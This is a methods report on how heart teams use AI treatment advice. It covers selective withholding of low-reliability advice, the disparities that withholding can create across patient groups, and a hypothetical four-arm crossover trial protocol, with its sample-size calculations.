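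Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the causes whose scores they could still see. The second explanation would account for the different result with the photographs, since each photograph involved a single question. A choice between PCI and CABG is also a single question. But many patients have both aortic stenosis and coronary disease, and a program that shows advice about the valve but withholds advice about the arteries could lead the team to neglect the arteries.

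The three cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between them and the later cases. Clinicians were randomly assigned only to the other two conditions, and the published tests compare each of these with the no-AI cases, not with each other. The experiment also favored selective output, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They therefore withheld every wrong score and only a few right ones, which no hospital's reliability measure will be able to match.

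Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only 2 points among those who had. The analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so practice with the software may not explain the difference.

In this experiment, withholding recovered 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost to the bad advice. If it recovered the same share in the 200-patient example, the team would decide correctly in about 28 of the 50 withheld cases instead of 30, and for about 160 patients overall. Detecting that smaller gain would take about 6,200 withheld cases per arm, nearly six times as many.

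### When the remaining advice gains trust

A program that sometimes holds back may seem more trustworthy when it does give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people online, none of them recruited as clinicians, who made eight decisions about personal finance. One group got advice every time. The other heard that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and got no advice on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers had picked at random. Both groups then got advice on the last two:

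| | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between self-rated experts and less confident people was statistically significant, though the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Self-rated experts who got constant advice accepted less of it as the session went on, while those who got selective advice did not. The researchers attribute this to lower mental effort, but by their own estimate effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. They found no sign that selective advice raised the experts' stated confidence in the AI.

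Surgeons and interventional cardiologists presumably rate their own expertise highly, so selective output could make them more willing to accept advice, which would help if the advice were good. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, so its results can't show whether people would also have accepted more bad advice. In the 200-patient example, three extra mistakes among the 150 patients with advice would cancel the gain from withholding.

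### Patients who get less advice

A single threshold can leave some kinds of patient with little advice and make that advice worse. Suppose that 40 of the 200 patients are under 70 and the algorithm learned mostly from older people:

| | Advice right if all shown | Patients with advice shown | Shown advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or over | 130 of 160 (81%) | 140 of 160 (88%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |
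| Under 70 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All | 152 of 200 (76%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 130 of 150 (87%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 87%, but three-quarters of the younger patients get no advice, and the advice the others get is wrong more often than before. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this pattern in real models. A model could be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right in the groups where it was least accurate, so withholding more cases lowered its accuracy for those groups further.

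The patients whose outputs are withheld may also share a clinical feature. In the liver study, withholding the 30% of scans with the least confident outputs removed mostly small tumours, two-thirds of them under 5 millilitres. For a heart team, the withheld cases might be younger patients, patients with unusual valves, or patients whose records are incomplete because they came from another hospital.

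Lowering the threshold for the neglected group would give those patients equal coverage but also more bad advice. Improving the model for them is a better remedy, because the 2020 study found that narrowing the accuracy gap before any withholding also narrowed it afterwards.

### What a trial must show

A trial of selective output needs three arms, in which teams see no advice, all the advice, or only the advice whose reliability score passes the threshold. The software should calculate and store this score for every patient in all three arms, so that researchers can compare how teams handle the same kind of patient in each arm instead of comparing hard cases with easy ones.

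The main comparison is between patients with low scores whose teams saw the advice and those whose teams did not. Teams that received a notice must also do about as well with these patients as teams that had no AI. If they do worse, the notice itself is causing harm, even if withholding the advice is still better than showing bad advice. Researchers should separately count patients who needed a procedure but were not recommended one, because total accuracy can improve while these omissions increase.

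Results for patients with high scores matter almost as much. With 4,300 patients per arm, teams would see advice for about 3,200, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 1.6 percentage points either way. If the observed difference is close to zero, that interval is just narrow enough to rule out the two-point loss that would cancel the benefit in the 200-patient example. Researchers should also report how often teams rejected wrong advice in these cases, where misplaced trust would appear.

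Studies should report coverage and the accuracy of the shown advice for each important patient group, along with the number of patients behind each figure. Obvious ways to group patients are by age, sex, valve type, referring hospital and the treatment the expert panel recommended. A silent study, run before any team sees the program, can supply these figures and the cases for setting the threshold. The trial should then keep that threshold and test it on later patients.

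Clustering by team raises all the required sample sizes. If each team judged 20 withheld cases and the intraclass correlation were 0.02, the trial would need about 1,470 withheld decisions per arm instead of 1,065. Researchers who use past cases could save time by including extra patients with low scores, but a team that sees a notice for every second patient may learn to ignore the program altogether. If the program would withhold its advice for a quarter of the hospital's own patients, about a quarter of the trial's cases should carry the notice.

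## A worked protocol for comparing displays

The trial below is hypothetical. It compares four ways of presenting an algorithm's advice to heart teams, to find which leads to the fewest inappropriate decisions about past cases of coronary disease.

| Condition | What the team sees |
|---|---|
| A. No advice | The case summary and the angiogram |
| B. Recommendation | The same, plus a recommended treatment |
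| C. Recommendation with uncertainty | The same as B, plus the predicted difference in risk, its interval and the equipoise band |
| D. Selective output | The same as C if the reliability score passes; otherwise a notice that gives the reason |

The software runs once per case, and conditions B, C and D all use the stored output. The case summary must leave out any score that comes with its own recommendation. In the Chinese trial of two heart team protocols, Ma and colleagues put SYNTAX score II on every team's form. If the trial described here did the same, teams in condition A would also get an algorithm's advice.

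### The rotation

The trial has 24 teams, each with a surgeon, an interventional cardiologist and a non-interventional cardiologist. That takes 72 specialists, 12 fewer than the Chinese trial recruited. The teams form six groups of four, and each group gets its own 80 cases in four blocks of 20:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Team 2 | B | C | A | D |
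| Team 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Team 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every team uses every condition, and each group of four teams judges every case once under each condition. Within a group, each condition directly follows each of the others exactly once. Teams are randomly assigned to rows. With six groups, 24 teams judge 80 cases each, which gives 1,920 decisions, or 480 per condition. The blocks of cases should be similar in complexity, in the treatments the patients need and in how often the advice is wrong.

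*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is a close precedent. In that study, 107 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays, 15 under each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In the more common design, every reader judges every case under every condition. For *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, six readers judged 119 heart scans with and without a coloured overlay, at least two weeks apart. This design gets the most information from a given number of readers and cases, but a heart team would have to discuss each patient four times and would probably remember its earlier decisions.

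### One case, step by step

1. Each member reads the summary, watches the angiogram and votes privately for PCI, CABG, either of the two, medicines or further tests. Nobody sees the other votes until all three are in.
2. The display appears for everyone. In condition A, the summary stays on screen for the same length of time.
3. The team discusses the case.
4. Each member votes privately again and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. The majority vote is the team's decision. If all three members disagree, they discuss the case once more and vote again. A split that remains counts as inappropriate, because the patient has no plan.

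The first votes make it possible to measure appropriate reliance. In condition A, the changes between the two votes show the effect of discussion alone.

Every condition includes the confidence rating so that researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. In the AMIE trial, cardiologists felt more confident because of the AI in 52.3% of cases, but O'Sullivan and colleagues asked only those who had used it.

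### Primary outcome and equipoise

The primary outcome is the share of team decisions that are inappropriate. Before the trial, an expert panel that has not seen the algorithm's output rates every option for every patient. A team's decision is inappropriate if fewer than two-thirds of the panel rated the chosen option acceptable. Because the panel rates the options in advance, its ratings can't be influenced by which display a team used.

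Cases in equipoise can't contribute much to this outcome, because PCI and CABG both count as appropriate. SYNTAX score II put 316 of the 480 patients in the Chinese trial in equipoise. If this trial used the same 480 patients and the panel agreed with the score, only 164 decisions per condition would test the choice between PCI and CABG. A display would have to lower the rate of inappropriate decisions among those 164 by 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 10.

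All 80 scored cases should therefore have only one acceptable option. But teams might notice that every case has one right answer, so each block also includes five cases in equipoise, which researchers analyse separately. The resulting 120 decisions per condition can show whether a display pushes teams towards one treatment when either is acceptable. The equipoise cases bring the total to 100 cases per team, or about eight meetings. Ma and colleagues planned one or two meetings a week, each lasting up to two hours, so a team could finish in one to two months, not counting any breaks between blocks.

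### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose 33% of decisions are inappropriate without advice, as in the guideline-based arm of the Chinese trial, and a display lowers this to 23%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs:

decisions per condition = 7.85 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.10² = 313

An assumed design effect of 1.5 raises this to 470, so 480 is just enough.

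Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give a formula for checking that assumption when each team switches between conditions:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

Here m is the number of decisions a team makes in each condition (20), ρ is the intraclass correlation within a block, and η is the correlation between decisions that the same team makes in different blocks. The last term is subtracted because a team's own leanings largely cancel out when it uses every display. Researchers rarely know η in advance. Arnup and colleagues cite suggestions to set it at half of ρ or at 0.8 of ρ:

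| ρ | Design effect if η is half of ρ | Design effect if η is 0.8 of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.30 |

A design effect of 1.5 is therefore a safe assumption if ρ is no higher than about 0.05. If each team used one display for all 80 cases instead of rotating, the design effect at ρ = 0.05 would be 4.95, and the trial would need about 1,550 decisions per condition and 80 teams in total.

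Arnup and colleagues also add an allowance for trials with few clusters, here 40 decisions per condition. That raises the requirement to 510 decisions, or 28 teams in complete groups of four. Using the same patients in every condition recovers some precision, so 24 teams may still be just enough.

The 33% is also a guess for this trial, because the Chinese researchers judged decisions against guidelines and included patients in equipoise. A pilot should estimate this rate and both correlations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays, based its sample size on four pilot studies.

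### Planned comparisons

The trial has three planned comparisons:

1. Recommendation with uncertainty against no advice (C against A)
2. Recommendation with uncertainty against recommendation alone (C against B)
3. Selective output against recommendation with uncertainty (D against C)

If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, running all three tests at the 5% level would give a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by three and test each comparison at 1.67%. This raises the required sample from 313 decisions per condition to 417, or 626 after allowing for the design effect, which would take 32 teams. With 24 teams, the chance of detecting the ten-point difference would fall to about 67%.

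The alternative is to test the comparisons in the order above, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first that is not significant. This also keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, and it needs no extra teams for the first comparison. It suits this trial because a hospital has little reason to care which display is better if the main one is no better than giving no advice. Researchers should still report the later differences with their intervals, but they can't claim them as findings.

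Neither method solves the larger problem that two displays of the same advice will probably differ by much less than ten points. Detecting a fall from 26% to 23% would take about 3,220 decisions per condition, before allowing for clustering. The trial is large enough to show that advice helps, but it may well be too small to show which display is best.

### The analysis

The main analysis uses a statistical model:

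log odds of an inappropriate decision = condition + block + team + team's block + case

The block term accounts for the effects of practice and tiredness. The team and case terms account for cautious teams and difficult patients, and the model treats teams and cases as samples from wider populations. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes an analysis that treats readers and cases this way. The "team's block" term allows for changes in a team from one block to the next. The model should also let the benefit of each display vary between teams.

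The analysis should allow for both the clustering and the switching, but Arnup and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which only 10% of trials with this design did so. The results should appear as both percentage-point differences and odds ratios.

This trial can't be used to find out whether weaker teams gain more from advice. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and the benefit of AI on the same X-rays, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate X-rays. A radiologist who does badly on a few unaided cases by chance will usually do better on the next ones, with or without AI. In this trial, using separate cases would leave only ten unaided decisions per team for measuring skill and ten for measuring benefit.

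### Carry-over

The rotation assumes that a team can go back to deciding as it did before it saw any advice. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, warn that such designs don't suit interventions with lasting effects, such as teaching that changes how clinicians practise. A team could learn from advice on 20 patients. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a way to measure such learning. Novices learning to diagnose lung cancer had AI help during training, during a later task, during both or during neither. Comparing those who had help only in training with those who never had it measures what the help taught them.

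Condition A is the most exposed to carry-over because only the six teams that start with it make their unaided decisions before seeing any advice. Carry-over could affect the other 360 of its 480 decisions. If the other teams keep 30% of the benefit, 30% of their unaided decisions will be inappropriate instead of 33%, and the trial will measure a benefit of 7.75 percentage points instead of 10.

To check for carry-over, researchers can compare the 120 early unaided decisions with the 360 later ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 10 percentage points either way, even before accounting for clustering, so the check could miss a carry-over as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect. If researchers find a large difference, they can analyse only the first block, but that leaves 120 decisions per condition, enough to detect only a difference of more than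 20 points after accounting for clustering.

Preventing carry-over is better than correcting for it, as *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* also advises. Teams should not learn the panel's answers until the trial ends. A break of at least two weeks between blocks would let habits fade, but it can't remove what a team has learned. Putting condition A first for every team would protect that condition from carry-over, but practice or tiredness could then explain any difference between A and the later conditions.

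Carry-over can make the trial understate or overstate the benefit of the advice. If teams learn good habits from the advice, they will do better in condition A than they otherwise would, so the measured benefit will be smaller than the true one and a positive result will be no less convincing. But if teams come to depend on the advice and decide worse without it, the trial will exaggerate the benefit.

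### Too little wrong advice

If the advice is wrong in 20% of cases, each block has four such cases, which gives 96 decisions per condition. Suppose that 50% of these decisions are inappropriate with a plain recommendation and 35% with the uncertainty display. Detecting that difference takes about 167 decisions per condition, before accounting for clustering. With 96, the trial would have only a 57% chance of detecting it. Even fewer decisions can be used to measure how often teams reject wrong advice, because their first votes will be right in only about 64 of the 96.

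Large studies can also have few cases in which the AI is badly wrong. In the X-ray study, the AI's estimate was off by less than 20 points on a 100-point scale in 176,130 observations and by more than 80 points in 371. The closer estimates slightly improved radiologists' accuracy, while those off by more than 80 points increased radiologists' error by 17 points.

The solution is to include more cases with wrong advice. Seven per block instead of four would give 168 decisions on such cases per condition, with the advice wrong 35% of the time. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers chose images so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

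The overall results then need reweighting. Suppose that with a certain display, 16% of decisions are inappropriate when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Inappropriate decisions |
|---|---|
| 20%, as in the hospital | 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 50 = 23% |
| 35%, as in the trial | 0.65 × 16 + 0.35 × 50 = 28% |

Weighting the two kinds of case by how often they occur in the hospital brings the result back to 23%. The weighting reduces precision about as much as losing 6% of the decisions would, which is another reason to recruit 28 teams.

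Reweighting can't correct for distrust. A team that notices how often the advice is wrong may start to reject all of it. Every display would then look safer and less useful than it would be in a hospital. Researchers can check for this by testing whether teams accept correct advice less often towards the end of a block than at the start. Keeping wrong advice at 20% would avoid the problem, but would require 44 teams. Adding wrong advice is the better choice if a pilot shows that acceptance of correct advice doesn't fall, though the differences between displays will be more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

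Researchers should tell the heart teams that the algorithm's advice is sometimes wrong and that the set contains more errors than usual. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the experimenter told six radiologists that the program's AUC was above 0.85. Quoting the algorithm's usual accuracy to heart teams would mislead them about a set with added errors.

The trial is also too small to show whether withholding advice helps. If a quarter of the cases have low reliability scores, only 120 decisions per condition test the notice, while the earlier example of withheld advice needed 1,065.

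### What each result would permit

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| C has fewer inappropriate decisions than A | Advice with uncertainty improved these teams' decisions on past cases |
| C beats A, but B and C are similar | Advice helped; whether the uncertainty display adds anything remains open |
| C beats B, but not A | The uncertainty display may limit the harm from advice; there is no case for using it |
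| C beats A, but with many more errors where the advice was wrong | The benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong |
| C and D are similar | Withholding is unproven, and the trial was too small to dismiss it |
| D has fewer errors overall, but teams miss more procedures that patients need | The notice may be causing omissions and needs redesigning |
| Confidence rises, but decisions do not improve | The display reassures teams without helping them, which is a risk |
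| Decisions are faster and no better | The display may save time, if the interval rules out a serious loss of accuracy |
| Teams agree more often, but decisions do not improve | Teams are following the same advice, good or bad |
| No display differs clearly from A | A benefit of several points is still possible |

The last row reflects the size of the trial. If C and A had the same observed rate, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 7 points either way.

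A live trial would be justified if a display clearly reduced inappropriate decisions compared with no advice, after weighting the results by how often the advice is wrong at that hospital. A silent study with a blinded panel can estimate this error rate. The display should also still help if the advice turns out to be wrong twice as often as estimated. In the example above, the display reduces inappropriate decisions by 17 percentage points when the advice is right (from 33% to 16%) and increases them by 17 points when it is wrong (from 33% to 50%), assuming that teams without advice do equally well on both kinds of case. The net benefit is about 10 points if 20% of the advice is wrong, 3 points if 40% is wrong and zero if half is wrong, so this display would narrowly pass.

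The live trial should then have only two arms, that display and no advice, because every extra arm needs its own patients. Higher confidence, shorter meetings or closer agreement between teams would not be enough to justify the display.
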